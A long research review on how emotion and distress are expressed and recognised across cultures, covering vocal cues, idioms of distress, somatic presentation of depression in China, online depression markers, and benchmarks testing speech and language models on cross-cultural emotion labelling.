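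The scores measure what listeners pay attention to, not how accurately they read emotions, and they are small and depend on the situation. Ishii, Kobayashi and Kitayama (2010), in *Interdependence Modulates the Brain Response to Word-Voice Incongruity*, measured how much the voice interfered when 43 Japanese adults judged words. Among men, interference nearly doubled, from 54 to 103 milliseconds, when the on-screen instructions included two simple drawings of faces. Among women, it stayed between 62 and 71 milliseconds. A listener's nationality is therefore only a rough guide to how much attention that listener pays to tone.

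The experiments suggest that different users of a voice assistant may rely on different cues. A system that relies mainly on words behaves more like the American participants than the Japanese or Filipino ones. It might misread Japanese speakers if people who listen for tone also express more of their own feeling through it. That is plausible, but these studies tested only listeners.

### Universal signals or learned categories

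Psychologists disagree about what a voice can reveal about emotion. On the universal account, which Paul Ekman made famous through his work on faces, a small set of basic emotions evolved with characteristic bodily changes and expressions. Anger would alter breathing and muscle tension, which would alter the voice in much the same way everywhere. Lisa Feldman Barrett, who developed the theory of constructed emotion, denies that each emotion has a distinctive pattern of bodily changes and expressions. She argues that the body supplies broad feelings, such as pleasant or unpleasant and calm or excited, and that the brain uses the context and concepts learned from culture to make these into "anger" or "shame".

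Ekman explains cultural differences largely through display rules, which may lead people to exaggerate an emotion, tone it down, hide it or cover it with another, as when a shop worker stays cheerful with a rude customer. Su, Watanabe and Lee, in *Enabling Internationalization of Affective Speech Technology using LLMs* (2025), cite research that associates East Asian cultures with more suppression of emotion than Western ones. They also cite findings that Americans value excited forms of happiness more, and calm forms less, than East Asians do.

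The two accounts lead to different expectations for a machine:

- If Ekman is right, a model trained in one country should recognise the same emotions elsewhere, except where display rules hide them. Its main error would be to miss emotion in people who restrain their voices, and developers could partly correct for that by adjusting the threshold for each culture.
- If Barrett is right, a model should carry over its sense of calm and excitement better than its emotion labels. It might confuse anger with joy, since both can be loud and energetic. More recordings from the original culture would not fix this, because the missing information lies in the situation and in the concepts of the speaker's own community.

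Scherer and colleagues' experiment fits the universal account fairly well, because listeners in every country beat chance and made similar errors. Critics of such work argue that a short list of options lets people eliminate wrong answers without recognising the right one. Scherer and colleagues reply that joy, as the only positive option, should then have been the easiest to identify, but it was the hardest, at 42% accuracy. They also think Hollywood films are unlikely to explain the similar results across countries, because the speakers were German radio actors and Germany dubs almost all foreign films.

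Beating chance is still a low standard. *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*, a textbook chapter, describes a 2010 experiment in which Himba and English listeners matched emotional sounds to stories. To count as recognising an emotion, a group had to average more than two correct answers out of four. A listener could meet that standard just by telling pleasant from unpleasant or calm from excited, and Barrett's account allows for those distinctions. But they don't fully explain why Scherer's Indonesian listeners often heard fear as sadness, since frightened voices are usually more agitated than sad ones.

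Recognising happiness in the voice may depend more on learning than recognising negative emotions does. *Cultural differences in vocal expression analysis* (2022) reports that participants generally had trouble recognising happiness, but that Chinese participants had less trouble when the speech was in Mandarin.

Acted recordings are poorly suited to settling the dispute. An actor told to sound angry has no reason to hide the anger, so display rules have little effect on the recording. Yet on Ekman's account, those rules are the main reason a model would fail in another culture.

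### Speech models across languages and speakers

A speech emotion recognition model takes a recording and outputs a label such as "angry". Geng and colleagues trained one model on Chinese recordings and another on German ones, then tested both in each language on four categories: angry, happy, neutral and sad. The Chinese model scored 91.4% on Chinese and 62.8% on German, a drop of 29 points. The German model scored 98.9% on German and 52.2% on Chinese, a drop of 47 points. Each model beat the native listeners in its own language, but the human listeners lost only 6 to 9 points when they judged the other language.

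A difference in pitch may explain some of the errors. Happy speech had the highest average pitch in the Chinese recordings, while angry speech did in the German ones. A model that has learned the German pattern could mistake a happy Chinese speaker for an angry one. The German model did confuse anger and happiness more than human listeners did. Barrett's account also predicts this kind of confusion.

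Culture does not explain all of the drop. Both sets of recordings were acted, and the labels gave the emotion the speaker was supposed to express. The German set came from a single professional actor, so the German model may largely have learned how one man performs anger. The recordings also differed in equipment and style. Even when trained and tested in English, the models reached only 62 to 68% on improvised dialogue, about as low as the Chinese model's score on German.

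Most usefully for developers, training on labelled examples in the target language closed most of the gap. Geng and colleagues took the model that had first learned from unlabelled Chinese speech and trained it on German emotional recordings, with 400 examples of each emotion. It then scored 98.5% on German, and the reverse combination scored 84.2% on Chinese. The language a model first learned from therefore matters less than whether its emotion examples include the language it will be used on.

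Examples of emotional speech are scarce outside English. Su and colleagues list five large collections, four in English and one in Taiwanese Mandarin. The English ones account for 555 of about 702 hours, or 79%. They warn that models may mistake reserved speech for indifference, or treat *aizuchi*, the short sounds Japanese listeners make to show they are following, as signs of pleasure. These concerns are reasonable, but the paper offers no new test of how often such errors occur.

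Even with more recordings, researchers would still have to decide who should label them. Collections of acted speech usually label each clip with the intended emotion, while collections of natural speech mostly use the emotion listeners perceive. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) compares the two kinds of label on one collection of acted speech, with five listener votes per clip. It cautions that where the vote was close, a different panel might have chosen another label. Given the in-group advantage, the listeners' nationality could matter a great deal for a model of Indonesian or Japanese speech. The same problem affects text. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), in-group and outside annotators labelled written African American English differently.

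Researchers have examined other speaker groups less thoroughly. *CO-VADA* (2025) cites earlier work in which emotion recognition was more accurate for women than for men. For *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* (2025), Danish teenagers and adults over 55 acted out emotions in Danish and English. Because the same people speak in both languages, this design can help separate the effect of a foreign language from that of age. But as with the German actors, the speakers expressed these emotions on purpose.

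### Whether voice assistants use the sound

Many voice assistants are cascades, in which one program transcribes the user's speech and a language model answers the transcript. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) points out that such a system cannot act on the voice, because transcription discards it. Newer systems, including OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, take in the sound directly, so they could use tone but don't necessarily do so.

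Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, gave models recordings of English-speaking actors who said neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in emotional voices. From the audio alone, five models identified the emotion in 16.5 to 34.9% of cases, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. Adding the transcript lowered the accuracy of one open model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, from 34.0% to 19.8%, apparently because the neutral words led it to ignore the voice.

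When words and voice expressed the same emotion, adding audio to the transcript raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score only from 38.8% to 40.2%. On sarcastic speech, where words and voice conflicted, it scored 42.6% with both transcript and audio, only slightly above the 39% it would have scored by always choosing the most common label. On laughter, sighs and other sounds without words, the five models scored between 15.7% and 22.7%. People in the experiment by Pell and colleagues recognised these sounds fastest.

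Developers have since replaced several of these models, but evidence from 2026 suggests that the weakness remains. In one case from *SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026), a user laughed about a class monitor's hilarious speech, and Gemini replied that a good speech can leave a deep impression. The words alone made the joke clear, so the failure was not only one of using sound. The benchmark also found that leading models usually handle simple vocal cues but sometimes struggle with complex ones such as sarcasm.

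The scores in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) also raise doubts about how much direct access to sound helps. On understanding emotion, a cascade from Inworld came first with 3.36, just ahead of GPT Realtime 2, which receives the sound itself, with 3.34. A cascade from Deepgram scored 3.28. The cascades may have kept up because the words in these conversations carry most of the emotion, or because the cascades pass along some description of the voice with the transcript.

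Audio models do respond to some features of the voice, though. *VIBE* (2026) tested whether a speaker's accent changes these models' open-ended answers, and found the largest differences in advice. Most of the larger differences held up statistically in a second set of recordings, which had only 24 speakers. VIBE doesn't measure emotion inference, but it shows that a model can be poor at recognising emotion from a voice and still treat speakers differently because of how they sound.

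The published tests suggest that voice assistants rely mainly on words, though newer systems make limited and uneven use of sound. How this affects people from different cultures is much less certain. Chen and colleagues do not break down their main results by culture. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* and *Hear2Act* (2026), which tests whether tone changes what an assistant does, both use computer-generated voices. A synthetic voice follows the conventions its speech generator has learned, so neither test can show how a system treats people who grew up with different conventions.

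A system that relies on the transcript would inherit the biases of text models, such as mistaking directness for anger. It would also miss users who say neutral words in a distressed voice. CO-VADA notes that speech recognition is less accurate for non-native and regional accents and for African American English. For these speakers, the transcript would be more likely to garble the one phrase that reveals distress, and the language model could then miss it.

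Using the sound of a speaker's voice would reduce some of these misses but could create new false alarms. A system trained mostly on British voices could have mistaken the falling intonation in Gumperz's cafeteria for rudeness, an error that a system reading only transcripts could not have made. Making assistants more sensitive to tone may help speakers whose conventions match the training data while increasing false positives for everyone else. Using sound also has legal consequences in the EU, whose rules on emotion recognition cover inferences from biometric data such as the voice.

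## How people put distress into words: clinical and survey evidence

Most assistants rely mainly on words, so their ability to detect distress depends on what distressed people choose to write. One depressed person might write that she feels worthless, and another that his head has ached since he lost his job. Psychiatrists and anthropologists have studied such differences since the 1970s, mostly by talking to patients. Their findings are usually summarized as showing that Westerners describe feelings while East Asians describe somatic (bodily) symptoms. The evidence that these groups differ in what they mention first is clearer than the evidence that they differ in what they experience.

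### Idioms of distress

The anthropologist Mark Nichter set out the concept of idioms of distress in 1981, after fieldwork in South India. The Havik Brahmin women he studied had few chances to air their feelings or seek advice outside the household, and bodily complaints were one of their main ways of communicating distress. Nichter notes that idioms can express anything from mild stress to suffering that leaves a person unable to function. A listener who recognises an idiom therefore still has to find out how severe the distress is.

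"Thinking too much" is one of the most widespread idioms of distress. *Thinking too much* (Kaiser, Haroz and colleagues, 2015) reviews 138 publications that mention it, including 60 about Africa and 41 about Southeast Asia. The phrase usually refers to rumination or to anxious thoughts that a person can't stop. Depending on the place, people use it for a symptom, an illness in its own right or the cause of another illness. *"Thinking a Lot" Among the Khwe of South Africa* notes that the Shona version from Zimbabwe, *kufungisisa*, appears in DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. Kaiser and colleagues warn against treating the phrase as a local word for a psychiatric disorder, because its overlap with depression and anxiety varies, often within a single culture. But a model that treats "I have been thinking too much" as a passing remark could miss a serious complaint.

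Spanish speakers from the Caribbean commonly use *ataque de nervios* ("attack of nerves") for an episode that can involve screaming, trembling and shortness of breath. Guarnaccia and colleagues reported in 1993 that people who had experienced one had about six times the odds of suicidal thoughts and eight times the odds of a suicide attempt. Yet in a Puerto Rican community sample, 71% of people felt better after their first attack. The term alone therefore can't show whether a user is in danger or has just released pent-up emotion.

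Some idioms of distress look so ordinary that outsiders may not notice them. In *Tension Among Women in North India*, Weaver describes how women in Indian cities use the English word "tension" for a state that includes sudden anger, rumination and sleeplessness. Nichter adds that people can express distress by asking for medicines, seeking diagnostic tests or adopting medical terms such as "hypertension" and "PTSD". In messages to an assistant, these would look like requests for medical information. Western countries have such idioms too. Up to 26% of US adults report lower back pain, which Americans associate with overwork and stress as well as injury.

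A list of such phrases would be of limited help to a model. Kirmayer and Young argued in 1998 that the meanings people express through idioms are often fragmentary, tentative and even contradictory, and Nichter agrees. But idioms can add information that standard questionnaires miss. Kaiser and colleagues cite a study in Sri Lanka in which idioms predicted people's difficulties in daily functioning better than a trauma scale and a depression inventory could on their own.

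Developers have little clinical data for training models on these idioms. *A Comprehensive Review of Datasets for Clinical Mental Health AI Systems* (Mandal, Adhikary and colleagues, 2025) lists 89 datasets of text, speech, video and brain recordings, none of which comes from Africa or India.

### Neurasthenia and depression in China

The best-known research on somatic distress began with a puzzle about diagnosis. Western observers in the early 1980s noted that depression seemed rare in China, although *Depression in the Planet's Largest Ethnic Group* cautions that there were few community surveys and that their results are hard to interpret. Chinese psychiatrists did see many patients with neurasthenia, or *shenjing shuairuo*, a diagnosis that covers complaints such as insomnia, fatigue, dizziness and nervousness. At one psychiatric outpatient clinic, the American psychiatrist and anthropologist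 Arthur Kleinman found that 30% of patients had this diagnosis and only 1% had a diagnosis of depression, according to Parker, Cheah and Roy (2001), in *Do the Chinese somatize depression?*

In *Neurasthenia and depression*, Kleinman (1982) examined 100 neurasthenia patients at Hunan Medical College and found that 87 met the American criteria for major depressive disorder. About 30% of these 87 complained only of somatic symptoms, while most also mentioned non-somatic ones. A model that flagged all 87 for depression would match the American criteria but contradict the clinic's diagnosis of neurasthenia.

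The results of treatment give some support to the view that the patients actually had depression and their doctors had missed it. With antidepressants, 70% of the depressed patients improved substantially and 87% improved at least somewhat, though some people recover without any drug. But a smaller share cut back on seeking help, and a much smaller share felt that their problems at work, at home or at school had eased. For three-quarters of the patients, the social meaning and uses of the illness had mainly to do with work. Kleinman concluded that neurasthenia is a culturally patterned experience of illness that can be related to depression or other diseases, or to accepted idioms of distress and ways of coping.

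*Political Depression and the Afterlives of Neurasthenia* dates the Hunan research to 1980 and 1983, soon after the devastation of the Cultural Revolution. How those patients described their distress may be a poor guide to how a Chinese student writes to an assistant today.

### Direct comparisons between patients

Kleinman had no Western patients for comparison, but Parker and colleagues compared depressed patients of Chinese heritage in Malaysia with depressed Caucasian patients in Australia. They studied 50 people in each country, according to InThinking, a teaching site. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (Sakai, An and colleagues, 2025), which uses such findings to test language models, cites their main result that 60% of the Malaysian Chinese patients presented with somatic symptoms, compared with 13% of the Australians.

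That gap of 47 percentage points concerns the complaints patients brought to the clinic. When Parker and colleagues asked about specific symptoms, both groups reported high rates of somatic and related complaints, such as insomnia. They also found no specifically Chinese cluster of somatic symptoms that could stand in for depression. In their view, depressed people of any culture may be more likely to notice and report bodily symptoms.

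In 2008, Ryder and colleagues tested how much the method of questioning affects the symptoms patients report. They asked 175 Chinese and 107 Euro-Canadian outpatients to describe their problems in their own words, then complete a structured clinical interview and a symptom questionnaire. Chinese patients reported more somatic symptoms in their own accounts and in the interview, but not on the questionnaire. Euro-Canadian patients reported more psychological symptoms, such as low mood, with all three methods.

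The differences in psychological symptoms were also larger and more consistent than those in somatic symptoms. Because other studies had found somatic complaints among depressed people all over the world, Ryder and colleagues suggested that the Western emphasis on psychological symptoms may be the more culturally specific habit. If they are right, a classifier that detects distress only when the user names a feeling uses an unusual norm as its standard. This problem would probably be more apparent in chat messages than in questionnaires, because what a user types into an empty box resembles the patients' own accounts.

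"Somatic" is also a crude category. *Beyond "somatization" and "psychologization"* (Dere, Sun and colleagues, 2013) compared Han Chinese and Euro-Canadian outpatients symptom by symptom. Sakai and colleagues cite it as evidence that the familiar contrast does not necessarily extend to atypical somatic symptoms.

### Why the accounts differ

Sakai and colleagues describe stigma as the most widely accepted explanation for somatic complaints in East Asia. Where mental illness carries shame, people can get help for insomnia or a headache without being called mentally ill. They may also look for psychological terms that carry less stigma. *Highly Sensitive Person*, a study of pandemic-era Tokyo, reports that visitors to a café used that label to talk about their difficulties. The label didn't require a doctor's confirmation or carry the shame of a diagnosis, but an outsider might take it as a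 comment on personality.

Other researchers have proposed that Chinese patients lack words for emotions, or that they suppress emotion to preserve harmony. Ryder and colleagues found evidence against the first idea, since Chinese and Euro-Canadian patients did not differ significantly in how hard they found it to identify their emotions or describe them to others. The Chinese patients did focus more on outside events and less on their inner lives, and this habit of attention, which doesn't imply a deficit, statistically accounted for the link between culture and somatic complaints.

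These explanations lead to different expectations for AI assistants. If stigma is the main cause, people might be more open about their feelings with a program than with a doctor, and the gap between groups should shrink. If the cause is a habit of attention, privacy should make little difference. The clinical studies can't be used to decide between these explanations, because their patients were dealing with clinicians and researchers.

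Some of the difference may come from the clinicians. Sakai and colleagues cite a comparison in which Indian psychiatrists prioritized symptoms such as pain and poor sleep, while American psychiatrists prioritized thoughts and emotions, such as pessimism. Patients will probably say more about sleep if their psychiatrist asks about it first. Clinical records from the two countries would then exaggerate the contrast between their patients, and a model trained on those records would also learn the psychiatrists' habits.

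### Signs of depression in online language

Researchers also look for signs of depression in what people post online. Many rely on small features of language, such as how often a person writes "I". Frequent use of "I" is one of the better-established signs of depression in English, perhaps because depressed people focus more on themselves.

Sunny Rai and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, tested whether language markers of depression hold for both Black and White Americans. They matched the two groups and compared each person's posts with their self-reported depression. More severe depression was associated with more use of "I" among White participants but not Black participants. Models that predicted severity from language worked fairly well for White people but poorly for Black people, even when trained only on posts by Black people.

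That last result is worrying because it rules out the easiest remedy. In speech, Geng and colleagues closed most of the gap between Chinese and German by adding labelled examples in the target language, but here a model trained on Black participants' posts still failed for that group. Depressed Black participants may have expressed their depression in ways these models could not detect, or may have kept it out of their posts. The questionnaire may also have measured their depression less accurately. Each explanation needs a different remedy, and only the first is mainly a modelling problem.

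Other studies compare people who have said online that they have a mental illness. *Cross-cultural differences in language markers of depression online* (Loveys et al., 2018) found that White, Black, Hispanic and Asian members of a peer-support site who reported having depression differed in how they wrote about emotions, thoughts and daily functioning. *Gender and Cross-Cultural Differences in Social Media Disclosures of Mental Illness* (De Choudhury et al., 2017) found that Twitter users in India and South Africa expressed less negative emotion when disclosing mental illness than users in Western countries. *Cross-cultural differences in mental health expressions on social media* (Rai et al., 2025) found that in posts about mental health, Reddit users in India more often asked for advice, while Western users more often looked for support.

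These three studies are weaker evidence of bias than the 2024 study, because a disclosure doesn't show how severe someone's illness is. Indian users who write with more restraint may be less ill. People who publicly disclose a mental illness, often in English, are also an unusual group anywhere, and probably more so where stigma is greater.

### Whether models reproduce the clinical pattern

Sakai and colleagues tested whether language models associate somatic symptoms with Eastern cultures and psychological symptoms with Western ones. Their persona prompts told a model it was a person with depression from the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan, China or India, and required it to choose its symptoms from a list of 14. Five were somatic (fatigue, disturbed sleep, changes in weight or appetite, agitation, and genitourinary symptoms), and nine were psychological, such as depressed mood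 and worthlessness.

The models chose one, three or five symptoms at a time. Half of the prompts only stated the nationality, while the other half also told the model to think carefully about its cultural background. Sakai and colleagues ran each prompt 100 times and calculated a measure of alignment with the clinical findings:

Alignment = P(somatic | Eastern) − P(somatic | Western)

Each term is the share of a group's chosen symptoms that were somatic. A positive score matches the clinical pattern. A model that chose at random would pick somatic symptoms 36% of the time (5 out of 14) for both groups and score zero.

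The main results covered GPT-4o and four small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In English, only 3 of the 30 settings gave a positive score, all when the model chose a single symptom. GPT-4o had the only large score, 0.35, when told to consider its cultural background. It chose a somatic symptom 73% of the time for Eastern personas and 38% for Western ones. The other two positive scores were 0.08 for Llama and 0.04 for Qwen.

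The main reason is that the models chose the same few symptoms for almost every persona, most often fatigue, depressed mood and loss of interest. When Qwen and Gemma chose three symptoms, one in three was somatic for both Eastern and Western personas, whichever prompt the models received. Removing the nationality barely changed most models' answers, and the answers without it were no closer to those for Western personas than to those for Eastern ones. On this test, then, the models did not treat a Western patient as the default.

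Sakai and colleagues then prompted the Eastern personas in Japanese, Chinese or Hindi. Alignment improved in 15 of the 30 settings, although an improved score could still be zero or negative. The table gives the number of improved scores and the number of positive scores, the latter calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Positive score in English (of 6) | Positive score in local language (of 6) | Score improved (of 6) |
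|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemma 7B | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Total (of 30) | 3 | 15 | 15 |

The average change across all settings was close to zero because a few scores fell sharply, including Llama's, which dropped by 0.57 in one setting. Only DeepSeek had a statistically significant improvement.

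Even DeepSeek's improvement may have little to do with culture. The local-language scores compare an Eastern persona prompted in a language such as Hindi with a Western persona prompted in English. The score would rise if the model associated Indian patients with "sleep disturbance", but it would also rise if the Hindi wording made the model more likely to choose that answer for anybody. Prompting an American persona in Hindi would help separate these explanations, but the experiment did not include that.

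Another weakness is the symptom list, which comes from the DSM-5 and has no entry for headaches, dizziness or general pain, although dizziness is a typical complaint in neurasthenia and 44 of Kleinman's patients had chronic pain. Even if a model had learned this literature well, its answers could not have shown it with this list. Sakai and colleagues acknowledge that the manual, which came out of Western clinical practice, may not capture how depression appears elsewhere.

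Developers have since released far more capable models than these five, so the results are weak evidence about the assistants people use in late 2026. Those assistants may well have learned the clinical pattern, but that would not settle whether they should apply it to an individual user.

### From a group average to one user

Sakai and colleagues suggest that mental health chatbots could emphasise somatic symptoms with users from Eastern countries and psychological symptoms with users from Western ones. In Parker's data, 60% of the depressed Malaysian Chinese patients presented with somatic symptoms, so this approach would suit them but be wrong for the other 40%. Even a model that reproduced the group average exactly could therefore misread a large share of the group.

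The clinical studies estimate how often depressed people in a group have somatic complaints, P(somatic complaint | depressed, group). A system that detects distress has to estimate the reverse, P(depressed | somatic complaint, group), which also depends on how often people who aren't depressed have the same complaints.

Suppose that 10% of users in each of two groups are depressed, and that 60% of the depressed users in the first group and 13% in the second write about somatic complaints. If 20% of the other users in the first group and 10% in the second also do so, then 25% of the users who write about these complaints in the first group are depressed, compared with 13% in the second. But if somatic complaints are an everyday way of talking in the first group, and half of its other users write about them, the 25% falls to 12%. The complaints are then a slightly weaker sign of depression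 in the first group than in the second, even though the rates among depressed users have not changed.

Comparing a model's error rates between groups is a fairer test than checking whether its answers match a group's average. This comparison requires messages from people whose condition researchers have assessed separately, including depressed Chinese users who write about their feelings and depressed Australians who write about back pain. Audits of models' severity ratings come closer to this comparison than a symptom-choice test does.

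The clinical pattern is still useful as a reason to ask another question. If a user complains of headaches and poor sleep, an assistant can ask how things are at home or at work, whereas a classifier has to score the words it receives. When Kleinman interviewed his patients about depression, most met the criteria for it. But asking won't work for everyone. Sakai and colleagues note that Parker's Chinese patients were less likely to acknowledge psychological symptoms even when an inventory listed them.

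## Benchmarks of emotion labelling across countries and languages

Most cross-cultural tests of language models cover everyday emotions such as anger, guilt and joy rather than clinical distress. Researchers describe an event, ask the model which emotion it would cause, and count how often the answer matches the label that people from a particular country or language group chose.

In an early study, *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023) compared how one multilingual model represents 271 emotion words in English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, and concluded that its representations are centred on English. They also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about pride and shame in the United States and Japan. They concluded that ChatGPT reflected Western norms even when it answered in other languages. Later papers often cite this conclusion, although it rested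 on 19 questions about two countries. Newer benchmarks are far larger, and their results don't divide as clearly into Western and non-Western.

### The same events in six countries

Belay, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 questions for *CULEMO* about how a person would feel in a given situation, such as leaving a restaurant without tipping the waiter. They used Google Translate to translate the questions from English into Arabic, Amharic, German, Hindi and Spanish, and native speakers checked the translations. At least five people from each of six countries (the United States, the United Arab Emirates, Ethiopia, Germany, India and Mexico) then chose joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or neutral for every question. The majority choice in each country became the correct answer for that country.

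Germany and India had the same label for only 29% of the questions, and the closest pairs matched on 55%. GPT-4's answers varied much less between countries. Belay and colleagues print its answers to seven questions, and for six of these it gave the same answer for all six countries. When the question described an arranged marriage in which the person had no say, GPT-4 predicted anger in all six countries, whereas the majority in Germany, Ethiopia, India and Mexico chose "neutral". An assistant that made the same prediction might offer sympathy to an Indian user who had mentioned such a marriage only in passing.

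German annotators chose "neutral" for 87% of the questions, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have scored 87%, more than any of the 11 models. The best model scored 72%, and GPT-4 scored 50% when prompted in German. GPT-4 therefore assigned an emotion to roughly half of the situations that the annotators labelled neutral. The share is 43% if all its correct answers were on neutral questions, and 57% if it got every emotional question right.

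That would be a very high false positive rate, but the labels are doubtful. The German majority chose "neutral" even for being accepted to study medicine, where the other five countries all chose joy. Germans probably do feel something at such news, but the annotators may have reserved the emotion labels for strong reactions, or German norms about showing emotion may have held them back. In either case, GPT-4's answer of "joy" counted as a cultural error.

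The evidence of poor performance is stronger for India, where no model exceeded 41% accuracy in English or Hindi. When Belay and colleagues merged the labels into positive, negative and neutral, GPT-4's accuracy with Hindi prompts rose from 40% to 62%, which means that many of its mistakes had confused one negative emotion with another.

### Scenarios selected for disagreement

*Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces CEDAR, a harder benchmark built from scenarios likely to evoke different emotions in different cultures. In one scenario, a guest at a celebration wraps a gift in black paper. Chinese, Arabic and Swahili speakers said they would feel embarrassed, while English speakers said they would feel surprised.

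Dai and colleagues started with about 42,000 short scenarios that GPT-4.5 had written from existing collections of cultural facts and norms. Three models (GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) predicted the emotion in each of seven languages, and the team kept only the scenarios where predictions differed between languages. After further filtering, 1,566 remained, 400 of them with pictures. GPT-4.5 translated these from English into the other six languages, for a total of 10,962 items. At least five native speakers per language then labelled the items, choosing from 14 emotions.

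The table shows accuracy on the text-only scenarios for three of the 17 models the team tested. The last column, calculated from the published label counts, gives the score for always choosing the most common label.

| Language | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 58% | 54% | 62% | 23% |
| Spanish | 53% | 45% | 34% | 22% |
| Arabic | 51% | 47% | 50% | 22% |
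| Hindi | 51% | 47% | 44% | 17% |
| Swahili | 46% | 50% | 38% | 18% |
| Chinese | 43% | 40% | 48% | 21% |
| Japanese | 36% | 43% | 30% | 28% |

All three models did best in English, but the order of the other languages varied by model. GPT-4o did better in Swahili than in Spanish, and Claude did better in Arabic and Chinese than in Spanish, which fits poorly with the view that models know only Western norms. Japanese stands out because Claude's score of 30% is barely better than it would get by answering "embarrassment" every time. Models in general gave too few answers from the group that contains embarrassment and sadness, typically by about 20 percentage points in Japanese.

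These scores understate how well models do on ordinary material, because the selection removed every scenario where the models' predictions agreed across languages. Disagreement between predictions is also an odd way to find cultural differences, since a scenario could get through because a model is erratic in Swahili, even if Swahili speakers see the event as others do.

Native speakers of the same language also disagreed with each other. In 79% of the text-only items, some chose an emotion other than the majority's. Dai and colleagues therefore rescored four models, accepting the second most common label as well. GPT-4o still did much better in English than in Japanese (F1 scores of 0.76 and 0.59), but Claude's scores were now fairly close, at 0.63 and 0.58. Some of Claude's apparent errors in Japanese were probably answers that a minority of Japanese annotators had also chosen.

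### Which emotions models overuse

Dai and colleagues also checked which emotions the models favoured, using a simple ratio:

Propensity for emotion e = number of times the model answered e ÷ number of times e was the correct label

A value of 1 means that the model used the label as often as people did. On the text-only scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 2.80 for anger, which made up about 4% of the human labels and roughly 11% of Claude's. GPT-4o used anger almost exactly as often as people did (0.98), but overused amusement (2.26) and happiness (1.85). Both models underused contentment, embarrassment and relief. They shared a tendency towards energetic emotions and away from quiet ones, but differed in which emotions they overused. Newer versions of both models have since been released, and a pattern that varies this much between models could easily have changed.

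In *Limitations in cultural context*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had native speakers and several Chinese and international models judge 200 words and 225 sentences in Chinese. The models agreed closely with the native speakers on whether a word or sentence was positive or negative, but they generally exaggerated how intense it was, most of all for ironic sentences and words about sensory perception.

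Exaggerated intensity would put more harmless messages above the threshold in any system that compares a score with one. The exaggeration would be a cultural bias only if it were greater in Chinese than in other languages, and *Limitations in cultural context* covers only Chinese. The team attributes the problem partly to exaggerated language in the training data and to models' lack of bodies, neither of which is specific to Chinese.

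### Why English prompts often do better

Belay and colleagues found that models usually predict Ethiopian reactions better when asked in English than in Amharic, provided that the prompt also says "You live in Ethiopia". The table counts how many of the 11 models were more accurate with each language when the prompt named the country.

| Country and local language | GPT-4, English | GPT-4, local language | Models better in English | Models better in local language |
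|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia, Amharic | 54% | 29% | 9 | 1 |
| UAE, Arabic | 55% | 48% | 8 | 2 |
| India, Hindi | 40% | 40% | 8 | 0 |
| Germany, German | 51% | 50% | 7 | 3 |
| Mexico, Spanish | 64% | 65% | 3 | 7 |

English did better in 35 of the 55 comparisons and worse in 13, with 7 ties. One explanation is that English text contains a lot about how people live in other countries, and naming the country leads the model to use that knowledge. With English prompts, naming the country raised the accuracy of the four proprietary models (GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Flash and two versions of Claude) by 3 points on average. It had no consistent effect on the small open models, and it lowered the smallest Llama model's accuracy by up to 21 points.

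The benefit of naming the country is less clear in the local language than Belay and colleagues suggest. They report a 21-point gain for GPT-4 in Hindi, but in their own results GPT-4 scores 40% with the country named and 41% without it.

Models also follow instructions less reliably in other languages, which probably explains more of the English advantage. Ministral 8B scored 61% on the Emirati questions in English and 6% in Arabic. Guessing at random among six labels would give about 17%, so the Arabic score suggests that the model often failed to produce a usable answer.

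Results from CEDAR support this. Dai and colleagues kept the scenarios in one language and changed the language of the prompt. On Japanese text scenarios, the open model Gemma 3 27B scored 36% with a Japanese prompt, 43% with an English one and 46% with an Arabic one. Better knowledge of Japanese feeling is not a plausible reason for the Arabic prompt to outscore the Japanese one. Dai and colleagues suggest that matching the prompt language to the scenario language may amplify stereotypes, but it seems at least as likely that Gemma handled the Japanese instructions or the Japanese names of the 14 emotions badly.

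The test of Gemma paired an English instruction with a message in the user's own language, which leaves the user's wording unchanged. For its English prompts, CuLEmo translated everything, including the question. A company that copied CuLEmo's method would have to translate its users' messages first, and much of their tone would be lost.

### The writer's country and the persona's

Turdubaeva and Lee separated two influences that other benchmarks combine, the country of the person who had the emotion and the country of the person judging it. They took 350 written accounts from each of 15 countries, 50 for each of seven emotions. Each of six models labelled all 5,250 accounts 15 times, each time with a persona prompt for a different country, producing 472,500 labels. A label was correct if it matched the emotion the writer had reported.

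| Model | Hardest country | Next hardest | Easiest | Range across the 15 personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | China, 62% | Sweden and Zambia, 69% | Austria and Malawi, 80% | 72–75% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China, 63% | Zambia, 69% | Malawi, 81% | 73–76% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | China, 59% | Zambia, 68% | Austria, 80% | 68–75% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | China, 58% | Malawi, 64% | Austria, 75% | 66–71% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | China, 55% | Spain, 66% | Malawi, 78% | 69–70% |
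| Mistral 7B | China, 46% | Spain, 58% | Malawi, 75% | 62–64% |

In the other five models, as in GPT-4o, the writer's country made far more difference than the persona's. This is partly because changing the persona's country changes one word of the prompt and leaves the correct answer the same, while changing the writer's country brings in 350 different events. Students in two countries may have chosen to describe different things, some of them easier to label. So the gap between countries reflects culture, subject matter and how fully the students explained themselves.

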